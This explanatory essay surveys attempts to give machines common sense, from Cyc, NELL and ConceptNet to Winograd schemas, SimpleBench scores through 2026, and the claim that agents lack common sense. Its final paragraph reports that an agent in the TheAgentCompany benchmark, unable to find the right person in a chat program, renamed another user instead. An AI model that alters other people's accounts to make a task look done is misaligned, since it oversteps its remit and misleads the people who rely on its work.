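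Inference needed far more work than the 1985 plan suggested, which counts against the idea that only the facts were missing. Cyc's language became expressive enough to state beliefs about other people's beliefs, but general theorem proving in such a language is extremely slow, so the team built more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One of them works out in advance which places lie inside which others, so that Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of following a long chain of links. Lenat says in a footnote that the general prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and that the team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier.

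### Did the plan work?

Lenat expected the hand-written axioms to "prime the pump" so that, once Cyc had enough knowledge, it could gather more by reading and by machine learning, starting in the mid-1990s. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus put the knowledge base at tens of millions of hand-written assertions and the effort at 2,000 person-years. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the total at about 30 million assertions and the cost at $200 million, and judges that the project failed because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

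The published figures support Liu on this point. A million axioms in 100 person-years is 10,000 per person-year, and 30 million in 2,000 person-years is 15,000. If a larger knowledge base made new axioms much easier to add, the rate should have risen by much more than 50% in 28 years. The comparison is rough because the person-years include programming and one general assertion can be worth many narrow ones.

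It is much harder to tell how much common sense Cyc has. Davis and Marcus report that OpenCyc 4.0, the public version from 2012, had 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, most of which only placed things in categories. ResearchCyc, which researchers could license, had 500,000 concepts and five million facts. Three outside researchers, Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, reported in 2010 that ResearchCyc was badly organised and very hard to use. It had more than 20,000 contexts, nested up to 50 levels deep in places, and some were almost empty.

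Davis and Marcus could not establish how much of Cyc dealt with common sense and how much with specialized subjects such as medical records or terrorism. The Cyc team had published no systematic evaluation of the system and seemed to have quietly dropped its goal of representing 400 articles.

*Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) explains why such an evaluation would be difficult. Experts wrote the assertions, so presumably nearly all are true, and checking a random sample would reveal little. The important measure is coverage, but nobody has a representative sample of commonsense inferences to test it on. If Cyc failed a question, the evaluators would also have to find out why. The fact might be missing, the search might take too long, or Cyc might rank a wrong answer above the right one.

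Davis asked the team to publish a good number of worked examples, with variants to show why irrelevant rules do not disrupt Cyc's reasoning. He also suggested that it choose a task Cyc could do especially well, such as ruling out impossible translations. He did not assume that Cyc was useless, and noted that its customers had funded it for 30 years. But few researchers outside the project used it, and in his experience even specialists in knowledge representation tended to regard it as an elaborate failure.

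The 2023 paper, which Lenat wrote with one of the critics, comes closest to a reply. It answers part of Davis's request by explaining how the staff wrote assertions and how Cyc reasons quickly, but it contains no test results. It also concedes that the knowledge base is often "not deep and broad enough" and that Cyc handles English less well than ChatGPT.

By then the project was commercialising Cyc through a company called Lucid. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat cited the "doneness of Cyc" as a reason. Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, and Lenat died in 2023. The plan for Cyc to teach itself did not work. It is still unknown whether its tens of millions of careful assertions amount to a large or a small part of common sense, because nobody has published a measurement.

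### Reading the web

A program can collect facts far faster than an expert by looking for phrases that reliably signal a relation. If it finds the words "pianists such as Evgeny Kissin, Yuja Wang and Anastasia Gromoglasova", it can infer that all three are pianists without analysing the rest of the sentence. If another page lists Yuja Wang and Anastasia Gromoglasova together with Lyubov Gromoglasova, the program can guess that Lyubov is a pianist too. The computer scientist Marti Hearst proposed the method in 1992, and researchers call such phrases Hearst patterns.

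Probase (2012) used similar techniques to build a taxonomy of 2.8 million concepts and 12 million links between categories and their members or subcategories. Davis and Marcus give its accuracy as 92%, which is good for an automatic method but still implies nearly a million wrong links.

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, began reading the web in January 2010. It gathered relations between individuals as well as categories and general rules. Five years later it had 89 million candidate facts, of which it held about two million with high confidence. Even those varied greatly in quality:

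| Fact in NELL, June 2015 | Confidence | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Louis Armstrong is a musician who plays the trumpet | 99.6% | Nothing |
| "Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch" is a scientist | 99.6% | NELL has taken two people for one |
| "Illustrations of swollen lymph nodes" is a lymph node | 90.3% | NELL has taken pictures for the thing they show |
| Stephen moved to California | 100% | Nothing identifies which Stephen |

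The contents were also lopsided. In June 2015, NELL had 9,047 instances of "amphibian" and none of "poem".

Programs that rely on word patterns also confuse different senses of a word. Davis and Marcus asked another system, Open Information Extraction, what is made of wood. The top 20 answers included "furniture" and "chair", but also "this one" and "all". When they asked what is located in wood, the answers included a cemetery, some cabins and the *Lewis and Clark Law Review*. The system did not distinguish wood the material from a wood meaning a forest.

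Better filters could remove many of these errors, but a more basic problem is that people seldom state commonsense knowledge on the web. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a search for whether people believe that cats can breathe. It returns tens of millions of pages on related matters but none that answers the question, because no one needs to be told. The lists that Hearst patterns exploit are most useful for names and categories that people do write down, such as pianists and amphibians, and these are closer to encyclopaedic knowledge than to common sense.

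### Asking volunteers

Volunteers can supply the obvious facts that writers omit. The Open Mind Common Sense project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which ran from 1999 to 2016, asked visitors to its website to enter words or simple sentences in response to prompts. More than 15,000 people contributed over a million facts in English. ConceptNet, the network that researchers built from these contributions, links pairs of concepts through labelled relations, such as "cake AtLocation oven", meaning that a cake may be in an oven.

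This avoids the worst errors of web mining. When Davis and Marcus asked a crowd-sourced collection what is made of wood, most of the top ten answers were sensible, including a table, a pencil and a picture frame. (One was "tree be plant and".) But volunteers do not work out consistent theories of time, space or categories, and it is hard to make them follow one that an expert has devised. Davis and Marcus show the consequences in a small fragment of ConceptNet:

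| Links in the fragment | Problem |
|---|---|
| Eating involves swallowing; a person is at a restaurant | Eating always involves swallowing, but people are only occasionally at restaurants |
| A cake is in the oven; someone eats a cake | Both happen to cakes, but not at the same time |
| A cook is a person; an oven is used to cook | "Cook" is a profession in one link and an activity in the other |
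| A cake is used to satisfy hunger; a cook is used to satisfy hunger | People eat the cake, while the cook prepares food |

A human reader hardly notices these problems, but a program that combines the links might conclude that a cook is a person who can be used to satisfy hunger. Davis and Marcus imagine a well-meaning robot that makes its owner's dinner out of a cook.

Links between only two concepts also leave out important details. ConceptNet can record that a restaurant satisfies hunger and that a restaurant makes money, but not that the customers get the food and the owner gets the money. Professional engineers could repair such faults afterwards, but the enormous cost would defeat the purpose of using volunteers.

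Even so, Davis observed in 2016 that researchers who needed everyday knowledge tended to choose ConceptNet, Wikipedia or the dictionary-like database WordNet over Cyc. Many of them seem to have cared more about being able to download and understand a resource than about its logical precision.

### Training a neural network on the facts

No collection, however large, will include most everyday situations. Even ATOMIC, the collection of 1.3 million facts and rules on which Choi's group trained COMET, had nothing about a person stacking kindling. Its entries are if-then statements in ordinary language about what people want, what they need beforehand and what happens next. An entry might state that if someone bakes a cake, that person first needed to buy flour.

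To build COMET, the group took a language model already trained on large amounts of general text and trained it further on ATOMIC's entries. COMET takes a new event and the kind of statement the user wants, such as what the person needed beforehand, and writes the rest word by word, so the answer doesn't have to be stored in advance.

Choi illustrates this with an example that Gary Marcus had used to criticise language models, in which a character called Gary has kindling and matches. COMET generated the inferences that Gary might want "to start a fire" and that he probably needed "to get a lighter" beforehand. Choi counts both as correct. The first is a good inference from an event that is not in ATOMIC. The second is less convincing, since Gary already has matches. COMET seems to have produced something usually true of people who light fires, without taking the matches into account.

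Choi proposes that machines keep everyday knowledge in ordinary language and use a neural network to generate conclusions as they are needed. In a logic-based system, someone must supply a fixed set of concepts and rules, but people can combine concepts without limit, and many combinations have no name. Adding probabilities to the rules does not help, because someone still has to write the rules. A program also cannot list every possible conclusion and score each one, and people who see Shepard's drawing do not first consider whether the monsters might be swimming.

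The obvious objection is that ordinary language brings back the ambiguity that spoiled ConceptNet. Choi replies that people learn most of what they know through language, despite its ambiguities and the contradictions in what they read. This is a fair answer for a network that, unlike a program following ConceptNet's links, processes "cook" in the context of a whole sentence. It is a weaker answer to the argument for statements that people can inspect and correct. Unlike COMET, Cyc can list every step behind an answer and the source of each fact. Choi lists consistency and interpretability among the unsolved problems.

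Choi calls COMET's inferences "remarkably accurate" but gives no score for them. The group also trained a related system, Delphi, on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements about everyday situations. Delphi has to recognise, for example, that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. Human judges rated 80 to 92% of its answers as correct, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, without such training. Moral judgement is only one part of common sense, however, and the group also found harmful biases in Delphi's answers.

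These results show that a language model in the early 2020s could gain a great deal from a purpose-built collection. But GPT-3 is very weak by the standards of 2026, so the size of the gain is poor evidence about current systems.

Another result from the same period weakened the case for collecting facts by hand. Choi's colleagues had GPT-3 write a new version of ATOMIC, and Choi reports that it surpassed the human-written one in scale, quality and diversity. If a model trained on general text could write better entries than people had, it had much of the knowledge before anyone trained it on a collection of facts. The remaining work was to extract that knowledge and discard the mistakes.

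### What the collections are for now

Cycorp now markets Cyc to businesses, for uses such as hospital operations and supply chains. An earlier medical project with the Cleveland Clinic illustrates what Cyc can add to statistics. Researchers had found many correlations between genetic mutations and diseases, most of them unreliable. Cyc searched for a causal chain that could explain each one, for example from a mutation, through a protein and a chemical reaction, to early osteoporosis. Such a chain often predicted something else that the researchers could check in patients' records, such as slightly raised vitamin D. This is a valuable use of explicit knowledge, but the knowledge is medical rather than commonsense.

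Lenat and Marcus also proposed combining Cyc with language models. Cyc could check a model's statements, or generate millions of facts too obvious for anyone to write down, which developers could then use for training. A language model could translate English into Cyc's formal language, which had always required experts. An early trial was only partly encouraging. When the team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, its translation had the date touching the object. Current models would probably do much better.

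Two years later, *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* returned to the proposal and noted that Cyc is proprietary and complex, which is a practical obstacle. The 2025 paper describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed.

ConceptNet is open, and researchers have used it both to supply programs with facts and to write test questions. CommonsenseQA, a benchmark still in use in 2026, based its questions on ConceptNet's links.

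## The case that common sense comes with large language models

If GPT-3 could write a better ATOMIC than people had, it must have learned much of that everyday knowledge from ordinary text. This fits an argument some researchers made well before GPT-3, that predicting text well requires much of what people know about the world. On this view, common sense should develop as models grow and train on more text, without anyone writing the knowledge down or building a separate reasoner to use it.

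In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) gave an early version of the argument. They held that large text collections encode human knowledge in ordinary language, and that a model trained on enough text can capture many aspects of that knowledge, "especially commonsense information".

The argument starts from how a language model is trained, which is by assigning a probability to each word that might come next in a passage. Suppose the passage begins "Maria knocked the glass off the counter and it". A model that has learned only which words are common will spread its guesses widely, while one that has also learned what happens to falling glasses will give "shattered" a high probability and "floated" a very low one, so it will usually predict better. Because training adjusts the model to reduce its errors, the model tends to learn any regularity that improves its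 predictions, including what happens to falling glasses.

This is also a reply to the objection that people seldom write down what everyone knows. To learn a fact, NELL, the program that read the web, needed sentences that stated it, whereas a language model needs only passages that are easier to predict if the fact is true. Hardly anyone writes that cats can breathe, but people do write about cats that pant, choke or need oxygen at the vet's.

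The weak point in this argument is the claim that predicting text requires common sense. A model can also predict much of a text from which words tend to appear together, as Google Translate did with its German verbs in 2015. It might rely on such shortcuts most of the time and have less common sense than its fluent text suggests. For most of the 2010s, the Winograd Schema Challenge seemed the best way to test for this.

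### A test that was meant to require common sense

Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Turing tests are hard to judge, and Kocijan and colleagues complain that clearly unintelligent programs, such as the chatbot Eugene Goostman, had won contests. A Winograd schema has a right answer that people find without effort. According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), Levesque claimed that any system that solved schemas as well as people do would have the commonsense knowledge that people use to solve them.

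The name comes from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers presumably rely on what they know about why officials refuse permits.

The pairing protects the test against simple tricks. A program that always chooses the nearest noun will get only one sentence in each pair right. Since the organisers planned to use one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, such a program would score 50% on average.

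Levesque also excluded schemas that a program could solve by matching words. In one rejected example, women stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", which is too easy because pills cannot be pregnant. In another, a racecar zooms past a school bus because it is going so "fast". This is also too easy, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text.

Few sentences satisfy all these conditions and still sound natural. Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, could produce only about three an hour. The standard collection has 285 sentences, and many researchers report results on the first 273.

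The challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016. Because schemas were so hard to write, the organisers used 60 pronoun problems from published texts, which did not come in pairs, as a first round. In one problem of this type, from a children's book, Mama sits down beside Sarah, and "she stroked her hair and let the child weep". Readers know that Mama is stroking Sarah's hair because they know how parents comfort children.

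Six systems entered, and the best scored 58%. Most of the others used hand-written knowledge that covered only the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

A logic-based system from 2019 solved 84.2% of the 285 sentences when people prepared the input and background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when a program processed the sentences. Its reasoning procedure was mostly adequate. The difficulty was getting from an English sentence to the relevant facts, a step nobody had automated. A language model avoids this step because it works on the sentence directly.

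### How a language model solves a schema

The method that Trinh and Le proposed uses no rules and no knowledge base. For the trophy schema, it has three steps:

1. Replace "it" with each candidate, which gives one sentence ending "because the trophy is too big" and another ending "because the suitcase is too big".
2. Use a language model to calculate the probability of each sentence, by multiplying together the probability of every word given the words before it.
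3. Choose the candidate that gives the more probable sentence.

They tried two kinds of score. The full score is the probability of the whole sentence. The partial score covers only the words after the candidate, here "is too big", given everything that comes before them. The two can disagree, as these invented numbers show:

| | "the trophy" | "the suitcase" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the candidate after "because" | 0.02 | 0.03 |
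| Probability of "is too big" after the candidate | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Full score (the product of the two) | 0.00020 | 0.00024 |
| Partial score | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The table omits the opening words, which do not affect the comparison because they are the same in both sentences. The full score wrongly favours the suitcase because the model assigned "the suitcase" a higher probability than "the trophy" before it reached the word "big". The partial score ignores that difference and favours the trophy. Partial scoring was generally better on the 273 schema sentences.

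The best earlier system, a neural network that also drew on knowledge bases, had scored 52.8%, barely better than guessing. A single language model scored 56.4%, and ten models combined scored 61.5%.

The choice of training text made a large difference. Trinh and Le searched a huge crawl of the web for the documents that shared the most phrases with the test questions, without using the answers in the search. They kept nearly a million documents, most of which told stories with long chains of events. A single model trained on these stories scored 62.6%, higher than the ten earlier models scored as a group. Adding four such models to the group raised its score to 63.7%.

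Trinh and Le also examined which words decided the answers. For each word, they divided its probability after the right candidate by its probability after the wrong one. In 97 of 133 cases, the word that distinguishes the two halves of the schema, such as "big", had one of the two highest ratios. They took this as a sign of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". That was generous, since a program that could answer 27% of the questions and guessed the rest would also score about 64%.

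### From 64% to 90%

Scores then rose by more than 25 points in less than two years. The figures below are from Kocijan and colleagues:

| System | Year | Extra training on pronoun problems | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Le's 14 models | 2018 | None | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | None | 70.7% |
| BERT | 2019 | A hand-written set and a larger automatic one | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | WinoGrande | 90.1% |
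| GPT-3 | 2020 | None | 88.3% |

People scored about 92% in one study of 143 schemas from the same collection, and 92% in another that used unpublished schemas. A third study reported a human score of 86.5% but did not describe its method. The best systems of 2019 and 2020 therefore scored close to human level.

The extra training in the table is called fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, as with COMET. In *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT on problems similar to Winograd schemas, and it beat the previous best result by 8.8 points. Two other language models also improved consistently when fine-tuned on similar problems.

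WinoGrande made fine-tuning possible on a much larger scale. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released it as both a harder test and a training set. Paid workers on a crowdsourcing website wrote about 44,000 sentences, using randomly chosen topics to keep them varied. Other workers checked that people could easily answer them.

The developers then tried to remove sentences that a program could solve by association, for example because advanced rock climbing goes with "strong" more than with "weak". They used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and trained many simple classifiers to guess the answer from the numbers alone. A sentence was a candidate for removal if more than 75% of the classifiers got it right. Repeating this left 12,282 sentences. However, the filter often removed only one sentence of a pair. By Kocijan and colleagues'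 count, 56% of the remaining sentences had no twin, so they had lost the protection that pairing gives. Some of the items also had other flaws.

After fine-tuning on WinoGrande, RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 90.1% on the old schemas and 79.1% on WinoGrande's own test. Some of its lead over the earlier BERT result may have come from the better underlying model rather than from WinoGrande. By 2021, a larger model fine-tuned on several commonsense benchmarks scored about 91% on WinoGrande, compared with 94% for people.

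GPT-3's result is better evidence for the argument from scale. A fine-tuned model may have learned to solve pronoun problems specifically, but GPT-3 had no such training and still came within two points of RoBERTa. It also scored almost 18 points more than GPT-2, its much smaller predecessor. Size seems to have mattered within the GPT-2 family too. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) reports that GPT-2, probably in a smaller version, scored only 59% with partial scoring and 53% with full scoring, and notes that adding parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) improves performance on the task. However, the schemas had been on the web for years, so GPT-3's training text may have included some of them.

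### Why passing the test settled less than expected

Some researchers had predicted this outcome. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in an email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without addressing the problem of understanding. A few months later, the computer scientist Ed Hovy remarked that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

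Kocijan and colleagues accept that the critics were right, and think their own most basic mistake was to assume that a machine would have to solve the problem as people do. People seem to use what they know about size and containers to work out that the trophy is too large, but a model trained on half a trillion words can learn enough about patterns in language to choose the right noun. It may not be able to use the same facts for anything else. A person who knows that an object too big for one container will not fit in a smaller one can use this to follow a story about packing, load a van or write a program for a robot, but the challenge tested only whether a system could use it to interpret a pronoun.

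The schemas also covered less of everyday life than their designers had hoped. Only one deals with what people think about other people's beliefs, and almost none deal with farming or with crafts such as knitting. The collection is narrow even as a test of pronouns, because the right answer is always something the text has just named. It therefore leaves out sentences like "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", where readers understand "they" as the staff, whom the speaker has not mentioned.

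Another weakness was that systems did not have to explain their answers. Several researchers had suggested in 2013 that they should, but the organisers wanted simple scoring and saw no clear way to grade explanations. Other researchers later collected right and wrong explanations for the schemas and found that models which chose the correct noun often could not pick the correct explanation.

These are good reasons to doubt that a high score proves common sense, but weaker evidence that the models lacked it. Kocijan and colleagues thought that large language models would probably also solve schemas on the missing topics. Their worry about models that learn a single task applies mainly to fine-tuned systems, and they acknowledge that the main study behind it did not examine models like GPT-3. The results on explanations date from the early 2020s, before reasoning models existed.

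They concluded that no set of many small, similar questions was likely to be an adequate test, and suggested larger tasks instead, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken instructions. The benchmark that has since become a common reference for everyday reasoning is multiple-choice, so it does not follow this advice, but its questions are much more varied than Winograd schemas.

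### SimpleBench

SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes more than 200 questions on space and time, social situations, and wording designed to mislead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the number at 213 in its guide, *SimpleBench*. Each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. The published score is an average over five runs. The test questions are private, so models are unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

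The benchmark's creator, who goes by Philip, at first wrote that English speakers could score 90% or more while leading models scored less than 50%. The human baseline turned out to be 83.7%, the average score of nine people. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, scored 41.7% in 2024. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%. In June 2026, the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the new leader with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 79.6%.

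Models passed the baseline soon afterwards. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from a browser company, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% on the leaderboard on 8 September. The introduction on the benchmark's own website still describes it as a test on which people do better than the best models.

### What produced the improvement

The November 2025 leaderboard allows a rough comparison between larger and smaller models from the same family. OpenAI's o3 scored 53.1% and the smaller o3-mini scored 22.8%, with both reasoning models on their high setting. GPT-4o scored 17.8%, about the same as guessing, and GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%. A score below chance suggests that the misleading wording drew the model towards particular wrong answers. These gaps fit the argument from scale, though the smaller models may also have been trained differently.

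Prompting means changing the instructions a model receives without changing the model. The standard SimpleBench prompt tells models to think step by step and choose the most realistic answer. A prompt designed specifically for the benchmark improved results only slightly, so better instructions explain little of the rise from 42% to 87%.

Training models to reason appears to have helped more:

| Model | Score | Reasoning version | Score | Gain in points |
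|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 18.9% | DeepSeek R1 | 30.9% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.9% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30.7% | 11.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 26.3% | Kimi K2 Thinking | 39.6% | 13.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.9% | The same model with thinking switched on | 46.4% | 1.5 |

The standard prompt already asks ordinary models to reason step by step, so the gains are in addition to any from that instruction. The last row, unlike the others, compares two modes of a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so both scores reflect its reasoning training. The small gain suggests that writing out more steps adds little once a model has had that training, although this is evidence from only one model.

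Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 scored 53.2%, below GPT-5's 56.7%. SimpleBench suggests that GPT-4o did surprisingly badly because OpenAI had optimised it for mathematics and coding at the expense of broader reasoning. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits o3-mini's poor results. If it is right, not every kind of training that makes a model more capable also gives it common sense.

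These comparisons support a modified version of the original view. The models improved enormously without being given a store of everyday facts or a separate reasoner. But the best results came from models that had learned both to predict text and to reason, so prediction alone does not explain those results.

### What nine people and 213 questions can establish

According to Tabbit, each of the nine people answered 25 randomly chosen questions, for a total of 225 answers. If every answer were independent, the margin of error on 83.7% would be about five points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because some people are better at such questions than others and nine people are too few to average out the difference. All nine were also native English speakers with at least school-level mathematics.

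This rough baseline is enough to show that o1-preview was far behind people in 2024, but not whether people or models are ahead now. Claude Fable 5 scored two points below the baseline and Claude Fable 5.1 scored three points above it, both within the margin of error. SimpleBench would need to test a few hundred people to measure differences that small. The safest reading is that the best models now do about as well on these questions as an ordinary educated English speaker.

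The scores are also a poor measure of what share of everyday knowledge the models have because, as Davis noted about Cyc, there is no representative sample. SimpleBench's developers wanted questions that were easy for people and hard for the models of the time, so the low scores of 2024 exaggerated how often those models failed in ordinary situations. The high scores of 2026 cannot be read as a percentage of common sense either.

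The results are more informative about the range of situations a single system can handle. In 2016, programs with hand-written knowledge failed when the pronoun problems differed from the published examples. Ten years later, general-purpose models match people on private questions about objects, timing and social behaviour, without knowledge prepared for the test. No system described in the surveys of logic and knowledge bases handled nearly as wide a range.

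Coverage does not guarantee reliability, however. An average over five runs does not show whether a model always misses the same questions or sometimes misses ones it can answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that models with nearly perfect scores on a single try did much less well when they had to answer easy questions correctly every time.

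## The case that the central problems remain unsolved

Sceptics think that common sense is hard for reasons that apply whatever the method, so high scores need not mean that anyone has overcome those difficulties. They usually start from a list of obstacles that Davis and Marcus drew up in 2015. Whether each obstacle would hinder any machine, or only people who try to write common sense down, rarely came up then, but language models now raise that question.

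### The obstacles of 2015

Researchers had hardly studied many everyday domains. They had incomplete theories of physical processes, plans, communication and interactions between people, and almost no theories of how ordinary people understand living things or social institutions. A domain has to be analysed before anyone can write axioms for it. This gap matters less to developers of language models, who can train them on text about banks and schools without a theory of either.

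Situations that look simple can also have a complicated logical structure. In the horse's head scene of *The Godfather*, viewers see at once that Tom Hagen is threatening the producer, Jack Woltz. Written out, what they understand looks like this:

```
Hagen expected that
    Woltz would work out that
        Hagen had sent the head so that
            Woltz would understand that
                Hagen could have him killed
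                    if he did not cooperate
```

This contains three states of mind, a purpose and two hypotheticals (what Hagen could do, and what would happen if Woltz refused). Each is needed to understand the act. If Hagen had not expected Woltz to work out who was responsible, for example, the act would look more like revenge than a message. In 2015, researchers could represent some relations of this kind well, such as what card players know about one another's hands. They did not know, even in principle, how to represent others or what correct reasoning about them would be.

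A language model can explain the scene without any such theory. But critics and fans have written about this film for decades, so a good explanation is weak evidence that the model could follow an equally complicated scene in a new film.

Plausible reasoning is an obstacle because it takes many forms and people mix them freely. Someone who comes home to an open front door may assume by default that one of the family is in, infer from the lack of damage that nobody forced the lock, remember that the door blew open in a storm last month, and discount a neighbour's report because the neighbour is often wrong. Researchers had theories of several of these forms, using probabilities, default rules or methods for revising beliefs, but they had no account of how to do all of them acceptably well or how to combine them. Any machine has to handle plausible reasoning, however it gets its knowledge,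 and reasoning models did worst at it in the October 2026 comparison with formal logic.

Another obstacle is choosing how general a rule should be. A rule that pushing a sharp object into something makes a hole would answer the question about the pin and the carrot, and would also cover nails in wood, staples in paper and a spade in the ground. But it is unclear whether it should also cover a finger poking through a knitted mitten, or a pin dipped in water, where the hole fills immediately. Engineers need a separate rule for every material if the rules are too narrow, but rules that are too broad lead the program to wrong conclusions, such as that a pin leaves a hole in water.

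A program could try to avoid the problem by comparing each new case with remembered examples, but Davis and Marcus reply that someone must then decide which features to compare. In a neural network, training determines the features, so an engineer doesn't have to choose them. However, the network may still generalise too far or not far enough, and nobody can correct it by rewriting a rule.

### The long tail

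In many domains, a few cases are very common and a vast number of others, called the long tail, are each very rare. Davis and Marcus illustrate this with three-word phrases. "Of the year" is very common, while "gymnasts writing novels" had no results on Google in June 2015, although any reader understands it. Such phrases are easy to find, and a single book review contained at least eight for which Google showed no other source.

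An example with invented numbers shows why this makes progress slow. Suppose 50 routine situations account for 80% of the drinks a robot waiter serves, and 10,000 unusual situations, such as a dead cockroach in the glass, share the other 20% equally. Engineers who prepare the robot for the 50 routine situations soon cover 80% of the drinks, but preparing it for 1,000 of the unusual ones raises that to only 82%. At 200 drinks an evening, the robot will encounter a cockroach about once in 250 evenings, but it will encounter about 40 unusual situations every evening.

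Davis and Marcus conjectured that many commonsense facts rarely appear in texts and are rarely needed. Few texts mention cockroaches in wine glasses, for example, and a robot seldom needs to know about them. Davis and Marcus thought this rarity explained a pattern they often saw in AI, where a project quickly reaches a mediocre standard and then improves more and more slowly.

The calculation assumes that engineers prepare for each situation separately. Davis and Marcus note that an intelligent robot would probably infer what to do about a cockroach from more general knowledge when it needed to, rather than store a fact about cockroaches. In 2015, that meant building a powerful reasoner and describing all the knowledge it would use. Language models can now deal sensibly with many situations nobody prepared them for. The long tail is therefore a weaker argument against the possibility of machine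 common sense than it was, but it remains a good reason to expect more mistakes in unusual cases.

It also explains a sixth obstacle, which is partly sociological. Isolated facts are easy to collect, but each is so rarely useful that a small collection has little value. A complete commonsense reasoner would be very valuable, especially in robotics, but most of that value would come late in the project, and software developers prefer work that produces benefits at every stage. Language models largely avoided this problem. Companies paid for larger ones because each was useful for writing, translation or programming, and the models acquired commonsense knowledge in the process.

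### How the list has changed

The 2023 report on knowledge representation by Delgrande and colleagues and the 2026 survey of reasoning by Anand and colleagues each have their own list of difficulties. Matching these lists to the 2015 list takes some judgement because the surveys use different terms.

| Obstacle | Davis and Marcus, 2015 | Delgrande and colleagues, 2023 | Anand and colleagues, 2026 |
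|---|---|---|---|
| Barely studied domains | Yes | Recurs | Renamed: weak grounding in physical experience, brittle reasoning about other minds |
| Hidden logical complexity | Yes | Only as a general problem of hard inference | Renamed: loss of coherence over several steps |
| Plausible reasoning | Yes | Recurs | Partly: trouble with ambiguity and contradiction |
| The long tail | Yes | Recurs | Renamed: poor results on unfamiliar inputs |
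| The right level of abstraction | Yes | Not on the commonsense list | Renamed: shallow abstraction |
| Little reward for partial success | Yes | No | No |
| Judging how much common sense language models have | No | New | Recurs: flawed benchmarks exaggerate progress |
| Combining different kinds of system | As a recommendation | New as an obstacle | Recurs |
| Sensitivity to small changes in wording | No | No | New |
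| Written reasoning that may not reflect how the model reached its answer | No | No | New |

The agreement between the first two lists is weak evidence because the second draws on Davis's work. Delgrande and colleagues add the social problem that machine learning's success has left their field with fewer academic posts and fewer students.

Anand and colleagues are more independent, but their list mostly describes how language models fail, while the 2015 list describes what makes commonsense reasoning hard. An engineer who cannot decide how general to make a rule and a model that generalises badly both have a problem with abstraction, but solving one problem need not solve the other.

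Much of their evidence also comes from older models and from subjects other than commonsense reasoning. They describe a test in which Yang and colleagues asked Llama 2, a family of models from 2023, questions that take two steps, such as where the author of *Emma* was born. The models were good at the first step, identifying Jane Austen, but much worse at using what they knew about her to answer the question, and larger models were no better at this second step. The largest effects of wording, falls in accuracy of more than 60%, come from mathematics problems in which researchers had added a clause or changed the numbers. These results show that the weaknesses were real, but they don't show how serious the weaknesses are in the models of late 2026.

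### The prediction about agents

Around the start of 2025, Marcus and Davis judged in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* that many of the problems they had raised in 2015 were still unsolved. They accepted that newer language models no longer made GPT-3's mistakes, but found that they made others. When Davis tested an OpenAI model, its answers seemed to imply that an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth, and it confused the upswing of a pendulum with the downswing. Developers could fix any one example, but new ones kept appearing. Marcus and Davis were equally doubtful about physical simulation and video-generating models. They thought AI lacked dependable reasoning about entities that "interact in space and persist in time".

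They also predicted that agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, would "not work well until major progress is made in common sense", and that this progress might require wholesale changes in how researchers approach AI.

Their main evidence came from *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates a software company with its own websites, files and chat program. A language model plays the agent's colleagues. The 175 tasks include programming, project management and finance, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. A second score gives partial credit. Half of it depends on the share of points earned and the other half is awarded only for completing the task, so an agent that earns three points out of four scores 37.5%.

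The best agent at the time completed 24% of the tasks. Marcus and Davis were more struck by the mistakes. One agent had to write its answers in "answer.docx" and put plain text in the file instead of making a Word document. Another asked a colleague whom to meet next, received a name and ended the task without contacting that person. A third could not find the right person in the chat program, so it renamed another user.

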